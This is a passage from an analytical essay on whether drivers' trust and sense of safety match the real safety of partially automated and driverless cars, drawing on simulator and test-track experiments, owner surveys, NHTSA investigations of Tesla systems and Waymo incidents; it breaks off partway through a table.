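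Most of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene. One recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". Another driver, who had read only the manual, almost steered around the bag but expected the car to do so. Some drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car so much because of its steady speed, its position in the lane and its distance from the car ahead. These were good reasons to trust it to follow another car but not to avoid a bag, so the drivers' trust lacked what Lee and See call functional specificity.

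The drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the obstacle at 6.24 out of 7, compared with 3.84 for those who did not crash, a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. An accurate rating would have been 1, because the car did nothing about the obstacle. Even the drivers who did not crash trusted the car too much on average, but they doubted it enough to act.

However, drivers gave these ratings after the event, and they might have adjusted them to explain what they had just done. They might have overstated their earlier trust if they had done nothing and hit the obstacle, or understated it if they had steered away. The ratings therefore don't show how well trust measured before the obstacle appeared would have predicted who crashed. The Munich experiment is better evidence that trust affects crashes, because the researchers changed people's trust before the danger arose.

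Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed how the 76 drivers reacted, from their first sign of surprise to gripping the wheel, steering and braking. Those who crashed were generally later at every step, including the first sign of surprise, which is what we'd expect if they thought the car would deal with the obstacle.

Seeing the car fail once did not prevent crashes either. Halfway through their drive, the 16 drivers with the manual had experienced the car drifting into the next lane, and six of them did not steer back. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Some of them may have come to expect the car to correct itself, because after the drift it returned to its lane within 18 seconds if they did nothing.

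The test track may have made crashes more likely. Some drivers thought hitting the target in a controlled test would probably not be dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag after reading the manual had decided not to intervene. Nobody in these experiments drove manually, so we don't know how many people would have hit the obstacles without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual driving with hands-off Level 2 automation in a simulator. Drivers reacted to hazards significantly later with the automation, and came closer in time to a collision.

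### Higher trust and more accurate trust

These experiments do not show that displays and explanations are harmful. A display that warns drivers when the car has failed to detect something could lower their trust when they need to intervene. In *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) expect cars to explain their decisions and plans so that people can reach an appropriate level of trust. They add that transparency may not be critical for safety at Level 5 but may still increase trust and comfort.

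A display can make trust more accurate without raising it. Suppose a car keeps its lane in 98% of difficult bends but brakes for only 40% of unusual obstacles. The table shows how often three drivers might expect the car to succeed at each task. The error is the gap between a driver's expectation and the car's success rate, averaged over the two tasks.

| Driver | Keeping its lane | Braking for an obstacle | Average trust | Average error |
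|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voice or display | 70% | 70% | 70% | 29 points |
| Reassuring voice | 85% | 85% | 85% | 29 points |
| Display of what the car detects | 95% | 45% | 70% | 4 points |

The display makes the driver's expectations much more accurate, while the voice leaves the average error unchanged and makes the driver more overconfident about obstacles. Researchers who measured only average trust would conclude that the voice worked and the display had no effect. Even the average error can hide the overconfidence, so researchers should report overtrust separately for the tasks in which it could cause a crash.

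They also have to define reliability carefully. Walker (2020) defines it as the probability that a system will perform as its designers expect in a defined environment. By this definition, the Volvo was reliable when it drove into the garbage bag, because the researchers had arranged for it not to brake. But a driver deciding whether to intervene needs to know whether the car will avoid the bag, not whether it will perform as its designers expect.

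Some studies suggest that information can make drivers' trust more accurate. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe two such experiments. In one, by Payre and colleagues, drivers who had trained with an automated system reacted faster in emergencies and had better-calibrated trust than untrained drivers. In the other, by Ayoub and colleagues, drivers quickly adjusted their trust once a car had clearly demonstrated its limits. Kraus and colleagues suggest using calibrated trust as a benchmark for the information drivers receive in advance, such as tutorials and user guides.

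Another experiment compared automated systems with low and high capability. When participants knew what the systems could do, they trusted both about equally on average. The researchers recommend informing drivers about a system's safety limits so that they can calibrate their trust. But this result could mean either that participants ignored the difference in capability or that they sensibly trusted each system only within its limits.

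The Volvo drivers are a stricter test because the researchers recorded what they did when the car reached a limit. With the garbage bag, 5 of the 16 drivers who had read the manual crashed (31%), compared with 8 of the 30 who had been trained (27%). The difference is 4.6 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 23 points in favour of the manual to 32 in favour of training. Training might therefore have prevented many crashes or none. The two groups were also in separate experiments with slightly different reminders, so training was not the only difference between them.

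Even a clear fall in crashes would not prove that drivers had learned what the car could do. A driver who distrusted the car completely and braked for everything would also have avoided the bag. To test whether drivers' trust was accurate, the researchers would have needed to include obstacles the car could handle and check whether the trained drivers let it handle them.

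## Road observation, crash records and opinion surveys

The Volvo drivers knew that researchers had arranged their half-hour drive. People who own a car with partial automation may use it every day for years, on roads without staged obstacles such as the garbage bag. Researchers have recorded this everyday use, regulators have reviewed crash files, and survey researchers have asked owners how safe they feel. But the people in the crash files are rarely the people who answered the surveys, so researchers can mostly compare perceived and actual safety only between groups of people.

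### A month with partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab gave people cars for a month and recorded their driving. One of these studies had 20 volunteers, according to ETSC's *US study shows drivers let their focus slip* (2020). The researchers noted when drivers took both hands off the wheel and when they turned to a phone or the console controls.

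Volunteers in a Volvo S90 could use adaptive cruise control, which handles speed, or Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also keeps the car centred in its lane. At first, they showed signs of disengagement about as often with either system as when driving manually. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show these signs with Pilot Assist as they had been at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Adaptive cruise control alone had a smaller effect.

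ETSC links this change to growing trust. That is plausible, but looking away is a form of reliance, which can increase for other reasons. Drivers may have become bored or more familiar with the car's menus. Familiarity can't fully explain the change, because by the second half of the month the Volvo drivers were also more distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. However, drivers choose when to switch the system on. Someone who uses it only on empty motorways, where they would look at their phone anyway, will seem more distracted with it even if it has no effect on them.

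*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a repeat of the analysis with groups of 10, 10 and 9 people. All three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist, but distraction did not always grow with experience. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, one group was about as distracted in the first two weeks as in the last two, and its drivers were doing something else for more than 30% of the time they had the system on. These drivers might have trusted the system from the start, or they might be people who use their phones in any car. In a group of about ten, one or two such people can change the result. The groups also used different versions of the software, and Ian Reagan of IIHS said his team could not tell whether that explained the differences.

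Some drivers did other things while still satisfying the car's attention monitor. David Harkey, president of IIHS, said in CDOT's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that if drivers learn from a system that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that. A nudge shows that a hand is near the wheel, but not that the driver is looking at the road or ready to act. On the test track, nine Volvo drivers crashed despite reminders to hold the wheel, and seven of them had been holding it.

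Steering design may also affect how readily drivers step in. Some systems switch off when the driver steers, while others let the driver steer a little and then carry on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that drivers used to the first kind were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. The researchers compared people who already drove different cars, so the cars may have attracted different kinds of drivers. But if the design is responsible, two people who trust their cars equally could differ in how readily they take the wheel.

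### Do trusting drivers watch the road less?

In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) asked owners about trust and attention. They analysed 1,137 responses to an online questionnaire from the winter of 2020–21. Only people whose cars had suitable systems answered the questions about attitudes, so most of those questions received between about 590 and 650 answers. The researchers recruited respondents at Tesla charging stations, in Tesla clubs and forums, on social media and among employees of Toyota Motor Europe, which co-funded the study. Of the respondents who named their car, 35% drove a Tesla and 25% a Toyota.

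Among respondents, 79% said they always monitored the road ahead when driving manually, compared with 62% when using partial automation. Respondents also said they texted, ate and looked at the landscape more with automation on. Seven reported sleeping at least occasionally while the system drove. A few people also reported sleeping while driving manually, so either they doze at the wheel of any car or they did not answer carefully. Nordhoff and colleagues point out that even rare misuse can cause enough accidents to matter. In a fleet of two million cars, 20,000 people would be asleep at the wheel if 1% of drivers slept.

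Drivers who trusted their car more said they did somewhat more activities unrelated to driving (correlation 0.21). Trust accounted for about 4% of the variation in these answers (0.21²). If both scores followed bell curves, about 57% of drivers with above-average trust would also do more of these activities than average, compared with 43% of other drivers. Perceived safety was even more weakly correlated with these activities (0.10).

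Trust may make people look away, or people may trust a car more after looking away many times without an accident. Enthusiasm for technology could also make people both trust the car and use their phones. In the Munich simulator experiment, drivers who received trust-promoting information watched the road less. Trust can therefore reduce attention, but judging from the survey, it explains little of why some owners are more distracted than others. Owners may have under-reported behaviour they knew to be unsafe, which could have hidden a stronger relationship between trust and distraction.

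A driver can also trust a car and still watch it. Nordhoff and colleagues planned to include the statement "I monitor the performance of my partly automated car most of the time" in their trust scale, but dropped it because the answers were too weakly related to the other answers about trust.

### What the link between feeling safe and trusting can show

Of the respondents, 87% agreed that they felt safe in their cars most of the time, 77% that they could trust the car, and 89% that they trusted it to keep its speed and its distance from the car ahead. But 21% agreed that they were concerned about their general safety most of the time, so some must have said both that they felt safe and that they were concerned. They may have misread one of the questions, or felt safe because their concern kept them alert.

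The researchers then fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regression equations for scales that combine several questions. They measured perceived safety by whether people felt safe, relaxed and not anxious. They measured trust by whether people trusted the car overall and trusted it to keep its distance and stay in its lane. The model gave a coefficient of 0.69, so a driver who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived safety would be expected to score 0.69 standard deviations higher on trust.

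The model does not establish whether perceived safety or trust comes first. Other researchers have assumed that trust affects perceived safety, while Nordhoff and colleagues assumed the reverse and surveyed each person only once. They acknowledge that they can't prove causation and that people may not distinguish the two feelings. Yet they conclude that making drivers feel safer is a useful way to promote trust, which would follow only if feeling safer increases trust.

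Nor does the model contain any measure of how the cars drove. If P is perceived safety, T is trust and A is the car's actual safety, the correlation between trust and actual safety can lie anywhere in the range

r(T,A) = r(P,T) × r(P,A) ± √[(1 − r(P,T)²) × (1 − r(P,A)²)].

If we take 0.69 as the correlation between perceived safety and trust, and assume perceived safety is uncorrelated with actual safety, the correlation between trust and actual safety could be anywhere from −0.72 to 0.72. We don't know the correlation between perceived and actual safety, and if it can take any value, so can the correlation between trust and actual safety.

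A manufacturer could also strengthen the correlation between perceived safety and trust without changing how the car drives. For example, adding a friendly voice would probably strengthen it if the voice made some drivers feel both safer and more trusting but had no effect on others.

### Crashes with Autopilot engaged

Crash files contain information about driving that the survey lacks. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after 11 crashes at emergency scenes with warning lights, flares or cones, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The investigation grew to cover 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

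NHTSA set 489 of them aside, mostly because it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. It counted 75 crashes with FSD Beta separately among these. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three patterns, and NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the fatal crashes for each:

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
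|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | None recorded |
| The driver seems to have switched off the steering by accident | 111 | None recorded |

Drivers had time to react in most of the frontal crashes for which NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these 109 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 150 metres in five seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 109 metres to stop from that speed, so an attentive driver could have stopped even for a stationary object.

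NHTSA also had data on how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78% the driver did not steer or steered less than a second before impact. The drivers had nonetheless met the requirements of Tesla's attention monitoring at the time, so, like the drivers in the IIHS studies, they could satisfy the monitor without being ready to act.

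We can't tell from these percentages how many Autopilot users were inattentive, because the files cover only crashes. If Autopilot fails to respond to a stopped lorry 1,000 times and the driver brakes in time 990 times, the files will contain only the other ten cases, and nearly all of those drivers will have braked late or not at all. The Volvo experiments avoided this problem because every driver met the obstacle, so the researchers could also count those who steered away. NHTSA also gives no matching figures for manual driving, in which distracted people hit stationary vehicles too.

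The accidental disengagements involve a different kind of mistake. A driver who pushed the wheel too hard could cancel the automated steering while the cruise control stayed on. In NHTSA's detailed sample of 55 such crashes, 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering disengaged. These drivers might have accurately judged how well the steering worked without knowing it was off. In the survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, 89% of respondents said they always knew when their car was in partly automated mode, but a driver who is sometimes wrong about the mode could easily give the same answer.

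NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. This is a claim about calibration, but NHTSA based it on crashes and an assessment of the car's design rather than on ratings of trust. Some drivers may have believed that Autopilot would stop for anything, while others may have known it might not and taken the risk.

The car's design gave drivers some reasons to overtrust it. NHTSA found that Autopilot combined weak driver monitoring with more permissive capabilities than comparable systems. When a driver tried to steer, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and resumed afterwards. NHTSA also objected to the name Autopilot because it suggests the driver is not in control. Other makers generally use words such as "assist" or "team" in their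 systems' names.

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. A software update made the warnings more prominent and added checks on the driver's attention. After crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether it was adequate.

### Investigations into Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has two main investigations into FSD, and both involve cars that gave drivers little or no warning. One concerns poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras, which glare and dust can impair, and the software is supposed to detect this and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In each of the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's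 responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The driver can see the glare but can't tell whether the software still detects the car in front. A system blinded by glare may feel the same as a working one until the car fails to brake. Tesla later developed an update and estimated that it might have affected three of the nine crashes. According to Digital Trends, NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

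The other investigation concerns traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light and collided with other vehicles in the junction. Some of the cars appear to have stopped properly at the light before driving through it. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable error, and Tesla has since taken action there. Other cars moved into oncoming lanes, sometimes giving the driver little warning or chance to intervene. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

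Of the 58 incidents, 44 came from complaints to NHTSA, and only three of those involved a crash. Most of this evidence therefore comes from people who noticed the car do something wrong and reported it. A driver looking at a phone while the car ran a red light at an empty junction would not have known to report it, so the complaints don't show how many drivers missed dangerous behaviour.

A system's crash count is also a poor measure of how much harm it does. NHTSA closed an inquiry into about 100 reported crashes involving a Tesla feature that moves parked cars by remote control, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). It did so because the crashes were mostly minor low-speed collisions and nobody was hurt. The visibility investigation covers less than a tenth as many crashes, but they include a death.

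Some drivers still rely on FSD far more than a Level 2 system allows. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, though they have not confirmed that the system was active. Tesla monitors drivers mainly with a cabin camera, and its manual warns that this does not work if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026, someone filmed a driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep, travelling at about 100 km/h in British Columbia. Digital Trends reports that when someone asked Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, in December 2025 whether people could text while using FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". A driver who believed him might trust the car more without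 having seen it drive any better.

### Why crash files do not give a crash rate

Researchers can't use crash records to determine whether partial automation makes driving safer, because the records don't show how often cars crash with and without it on similar roads. NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives data only about crashes severe enough to set off airbags or other explosive safety devices, and that even then a damaged antenna or poor phone coverage can prevent a report. Only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US set off an airbag. Many other manufacturers learn of crashes mainly when customers file claims, so a company may have more reported crashes just because it learns of more of them.

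Companies also count different crashes. Federal rules require makers to report a crash if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, while Tesla's statistics use a five-second window. If a driver switches FSD off 20 seconds before a crash, the crash belongs in the federal records but does not count against FSD in Tesla's figures.

It may still be impossible to tell whether the system caused a crash. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two cases from October 2025 in which a Tesla stopped in the middle of a motorway and other vehicles hit it, killing the driver. The system may have braked for no reason, or it may have stopped the car because the driver had fallen ill or asleep. Tesla redacted the descriptions of the crashes and the software versions, so readers can't tell whether the cars were using Autopilot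 or FSD. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that redacted records have made it hard for the public to learn from later cases too.

Tesla's own comparison of FSD with the average US driver has also been criticized. In a June letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation, called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading, and said such claims may affect how drivers use FSD.

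Insurance claims could be a better source because they include many crashes that do not set off an airbag, but insurers usually know only which cars have a system, not when it was on. If owners use the system for 20% of their miles and it halves their crashes during those miles, their total claims fall by only 10% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9), assuming all miles are equally risky. If people who buy the system are 10% more likely than other drivers to crash even without it, the benefit almost disappears from the claims data. If buyers are unusually careful, a system that has no effect could appear to reduce crashes.

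### The record of driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no driver whose attention can slip, so its crash rate is a better measure of how safely the vehicle itself behaves. Waymo says its taxis have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. The uncertainty in this figure depends on how many crashes it is based on. If human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo had one, the reduction would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 99.9%. If the numbers were 100 and 5, the interval would narrow to between 88% and 98%.

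Waymo's measured safety also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Tesla's claimed advantage falls from nine times to three when the comparison is with manually driven Teslas instead of all US drivers. For Waymo, a fair benchmark would be people driving similar cars on the same streets at the same times. National averages would include rural roads, old cars, and drunk drivers at hours when a taxi company might do little business.

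Waymo's cars have also repeatedly made mistakes that a crash rate does not fully reflect. They passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo completed a software fix in November 2025, but most of the incidents happened after that, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix in November 2026. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is also investigating.

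In January 2026 a Waymo car stopped correctly behind a school bus but drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that there were no children. That month another Waymo car, which had been travelling at about 17 mph, hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. In April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for a flooded road but drove into it, although its software had detected that the water might be too deep. HeadTopics reports that Waymo taxis also entered closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks.

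Cars can have a low crash rate despite all these failures. A car that passes a school bus usually hits nobody, because no child is in the road at that moment. Such incidents could still be useful warnings, because they are far more common than serious crashes and show situations that the car handles badly.

Passengers may not notice these failures or feel endangered by them. Someone reading in the back seat could miss a school bus at the side of the road. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis stopped at dead traffic lights and blocked the street, delaying one emergency vehicle by 40 minutes. A passenger in a stopped taxi might have felt safe while the delay endangered whoever needed the emergency vehicle. The US Department of Transportation has told developers that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public",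 according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

Tesla's driverless service has a much shorter record. In October 2026 NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that about 1,000 of Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. Its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. A passenger could find the ride smooth and punctual partly because the car was speeding.

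### People who have ridden and people who have not

Waymo's 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026 show that many people are willing to ride in driverless cars. People who already trust these cars are more likely to ride in them, so even if surveys find that riders trust them more than other people do, that would not show that riding reassures people.

Suppose that 40 of 100 people trust driverless cars. Of these, 30 take a ride, as do 6 of the 60 who don't trust the cars, and nobody changes their mind. A survey would then find that 83% of riders trust the cars (30 of 36), compared with 16% of non-riders (10 of 64), even though riding had no effect on trust.

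Riders who have a bad experience may also stop riding, so a survey of regular passengers would miss many of the people whose trust fell. Surveying the same people before and after their first ride would be better, and offering free rides to a random half of a group would be better still. The Ulm researchers questioned only 11 passengers before and after a real ride.

Trials of other systems have a similar problem. Nordhoff and colleagues cite a European project in which more than 80% of people who tested Level 3 cars felt safe with the system on, and more than 60% felt safe when they had to take over. They had used the cars, but they had also agreed to test them, so they may not be typical of other drivers.

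### Comparing groups and comparing people

Trust can be too high for one kind of system and too low for another. Anyone who sleeps while a Level 2 car drives is relying on it too much, whatever its crash rate, because the system needs the driver to watch the road. In interviews, 93% of Tesla owners trusted Autopilot, and NHTSA's files show that some of its users did not brake for hazards in plain view. Some of the 93% may still have been right to trust it, since an owner can trust the car to keep a safe distance from the one ahead, which it does well, and still watch for a stopped fire engine.

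People may trust driverless cars too little. Most passengers in the Ulm simulator said they would rather have a human drive them. People may feel the same about Waymo because they think a human would be safer. If so, they are mistaken if Waymo's rate of serious crashes per mile really is half that of human drivers or lower. However, the 95% figure comes from Waymo itself, and the Ulm passengers were judging a different car. People may also prefer a human driver for reasons other than safety.

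Even if the groups differed in this way, it would not follow that people's feelings are unrelated to what their own cars do. In this invented example, three owners of a Level 2 car and three passengers of a driverless taxi rate their trust out of 10 after a year in which each noticed some dangerous errors:

| Person | Dangerous errors noticed | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Owner A | 4 | 9 |
| Owner B | 5 | 8 |
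| Owner C | 6 | 7 |
| Passenger D | 0 | 6 |
| Passenger E | 1 | 5 |
| Passenger F | 2 | 4 |

The owners' cars made more errors, but the owners trusted them more, so trust rises with errors across all six people (a correlation of 0.63). Within each group, however, each extra error goes with one point less trust. The owners may trust their cars more because they chose and paid for them, or because they can brake. Each person's trust could still fall whenever their own car does something dangerous.

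Conversely, owners of a safer model might trust it more on average because they had read about its crash tests, even if none of them changed their mind after a near miss. To find out what a particular person's trust and sense of safety respond to, researchers would have to question that person repeatedly and compare the answers with recordings from their car. The month-long IIHS trials came close to this, and daily trust ratings would let researchers check whether a driver's trust had risen before they began to look away from the road.

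## Why mismatches in danger count for more than mismatches in ordinary driving

Drivers may see hundreds of small mismatches before they see one that could kill somebody. If a car moves into the left lane of an empty motorway for no apparent reason, the driver does not expect it, but the mismatch is benign because the move hardly changes the chance of harm. If a car does not brake for a lorry crossing its path, the mismatch is dangerous.

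Whether a mismatch is dangerous depends on the manoeuvre and the surroundings, not on whether anybody gets hurt. The odd lane change would be dangerous with a motorcyclist alongside. A car that fails to detect a stop sign at a busy junction has done something dangerous even if it gets across safely, because it would also have driven on if traffic had been coming. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) quotes an international standard for machine safety that defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

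### Danger as it is and danger as the driver sees it

Drivers can only react to the danger they perceive. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) tested two failures in a driving simulator at Coventry University. The 37 people who completed the study rode in a Level 3 car while doing a word search. On one drive, the turn signals failed to come on when the car overtook, and nothing alerted the driver. On another, a message demanding £200 in Bitcoin for the driver's personal data appeared on the screen as the car began to overtake, but the car drove exactly as before. A third drive had no failure.

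The ransom demand seems to have disturbed people more than the missing signals did, even though on a real road the missing signals would have given drivers behind less warning. After the missing signals, 32 drivers went back to their word search, compared with 24 after the ransom demand (p = 0.017). Six drivers took over after the missing signals and nine after the ransom demand, but this difference was not significant. Nobody took over on the drive without a failure. Scores on a questionnaire about trust in the situation did not differ significantly between the drives.

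The drivers who worried about the ransom demand may have been right, because someone who can take over the screen might also be able to interfere with the steering. But the experiment shows that a failure affecting road safety can attract less attention than one that doesn't change how the car drives.

Drivers also tolerate many harmless mismatches. In the road study by Stapel and colleagues, the steering support often conflicted with the driver. Afterwards, drivers' average agreement that the automation had always acted appropriately was only 34%, but their average trust in it was 65%. They may have thought its mistakes were minor and easy to correct, which would be a reasonable way to judge steering support.

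### Expected harm

The simplest reason to give dangerous mismatches more weight is that they do more harm. For any kind of failure,

expected loss = chance of the failure × chance that the driver does not correct it × severity.

Trust matters because it can raise the chance that the driver does not correct the failure. In this illustration, with invented numbers, a trusting driver leaves 8 percentage points more of each kind of failure uncorrected than a wary one:

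| | Odd lane choice | Failure to brake for a crossing lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Times a year | 200 | 0.1 |
| Loss each time, if uncorrected | $0.10 | $1,000,000 |
| Left uncorrected by a wary driver | 90% | 2% |
| Left uncorrected by a trusting driver | 98% | 10% |
| Expected yearly loss, wary driver | $18 | $2,000 |
| Expected yearly loss, trusting driver | $19.60 | $10,000 |

The car makes 2,000 odd lane choices for every failure to brake, but failures to brake account for $8,000 of the yearly cost of the extra trust, and odd lane choices account for only $1.60.

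There is some evidence that trust has this effect. In the Munich simulator experiment, drivers who had received trust-promoting information took over more than a second later than the others. But drivers rely on a car more in some conditions than in others, and they may become more careful when they can see the risk is higher.

Ebinger and colleagues tested this with 40 drivers of a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway, who could watch YouTube videos while the car drove. The first drive was in sunshine. In the second, heavy rain reduced visibility, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers told drivers that half of their payment depended on how well they drove. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 out of 7. Drivers took control an average of 3.3 times per drive, up from 1.3, and looked at the videos 27% of the time, down from 42%.

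Everyone did the sunny drive first, and the rain, the swerves and the money were all introduced at the same time, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of them made drivers more careful. But all three were easy to notice. Misplaced trust should therefore do the most harm when the danger is hard to notice, as when a car in good weather approaches a lorry it has not detected. Even a driver who is watching the road may then wait too long to intervene, as some of the Volvo drivers did on the test track.

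Under the same formula, a mismatch with moderate consequences can cause more total harm than a deadly one if it happens often enough.

### What an average leaves out

A driver's sense of safety can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong when somebody's life depends on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car meets 1,000 situations, handling all 995 ordinary ones well but failing in 4 of the 5 dangerous ones. A driver who feels safe in all of them is right 996 times out of 1,000. Another driver feels uneasy in all 5 dangerous situations and, needlessly, in 45 ordinary ones.

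| Driver | Right in ordinary situations | Right in dangerous situations | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always feels safe | 995 of 995 | 1 of 5 | 99.6% |
| Sometimes feels uneasy | 950 of 995 | 4 of 5 | 95.4% |

The driver who always feels safe judges the car correctly more often, but gets no warning of any of the four failures. The other driver is warned of all four and is needlessly uneasy 46 times. The uneasy driver's feelings are more useful if missing a failure is more than 11.5 times as bad as a moment of needless unease (46 ÷ 4). Missing a failure to brake for a lorry is surely much worse than that.

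This example shows only that researchers could not tell from an average whether real drivers' feelings stop matching the car's safety in dangerous situations. They might not observe a dangerous situation at all, since a random sample of 100 situations from this car's driving would have a 61% chance of containing none (0.995^100). They can solve this by including enough dangerous situations and reporting them separately. Suryana and colleagues did not report them separately in their table of Tesla drivers' remarks.

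Researchers can avoid this problem by staging dangerous situations, but a simulator drive with a failure every few minutes presents danger far more often than ordinary driving does, and participants soon learn to expect it. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) describes this difficulty. Its participants evidently expected some failures even though the researchers had randomised the events and spaced them unevenly. Earlier research suggests that trust does not fall when people expect failures within a short period.

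### What one failure can reveal

A dangerous failure can also be better evidence of a fault than many odd lane choices. If a sound car fails to brake for 1 in 1,000 crossing vehicles and a faulty one fails to brake for 1 in 5, a single failure is 200 times as likely in the faulty car. If an odd lane choice is only 1.1 times as likely in the faulty car, it would take 56 odd lane choices to provide as much evidence (1.1^56 ≈ 208), and more if we count the miles without one, which are slight evidence that the car is sound.

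The failure to brake is informative because sound cars rarely make it. If a child runs out two metres in front of a car, no car can stop in time, so hitting the child would be terrible but wouldn't show whether the car was faulty. Developers work hardest to prevent dangerous failures, so such failures should usually be rare in good cars and therefore informative.

A failure is also stronger evidence about some of a car's abilities than about others. According to *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), an incorrect explanation, a forgotten preference and a failed manoeuvre affect different expectations. If a car can talk to its driver, a successful conversation after a failed manoeuvre could lead the driver to accept the car again before its driving has improved. To find out whether trust had recovered for a good reason, researchers would need to look at which tasks the driver later gave the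 car, as well as how the driver felt just after the conversation.

### Why trust is lost faster than it is gained

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, studied trust in the people who manage hazards such as nuclear power. He found that negative events affected trust much more than positive ones, and called this the asymmetry principle, meaning that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found a similar pattern in a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food.

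Slovic saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, not a result of public ignorance or irrationality. He thought technological and social changes had amplified these conflicts by systematically destroying trust. His explanation is about institutions, so it applies better to trust in a carmaker whose crashes are in the news than to one driver's trust in one car.

A simpler reason for a driver's trust to fall faster than it rises is that one failure is much stronger evidence than one mile without a failure. In an earlier example, one car failed every 10,000 miles and a safer one every 100,000. A failure in any given mile is ten times as likely in the less safe car, while a mile without a failure is only about 1.00009 times as likely in the safer one. Canceling the evidence from one failure would take about 25,600 clean miles, so a driver could be perfectly calibrated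 even if they lost trust in a second and took two years to regain it.

People's existing opinions matter too. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which people's response to news depended on their initial trust in the nuclear power industry or the food supply, as well as on whether the news was good or bad. Someone enthusiastic about automated vehicles might similarly dismiss a car's late braking as a one-off.

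### How far trust falls and how soon it recovers

If drivers respond as the preceding arguments suggest they should, their trust should fall further and recover more slowly after a more dangerous failure. Kraus et al. measured trust repeatedly during simulated motorway drives in a Level 3 car, in two studies with 31 and 47 people. For some participants, the car malfunctioned halfway through. It gave a visual and an audible signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

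In the second study, the researchers told some participants beforehand what could cause a malfunction and let them experience one in practice. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows:

| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after | After further driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
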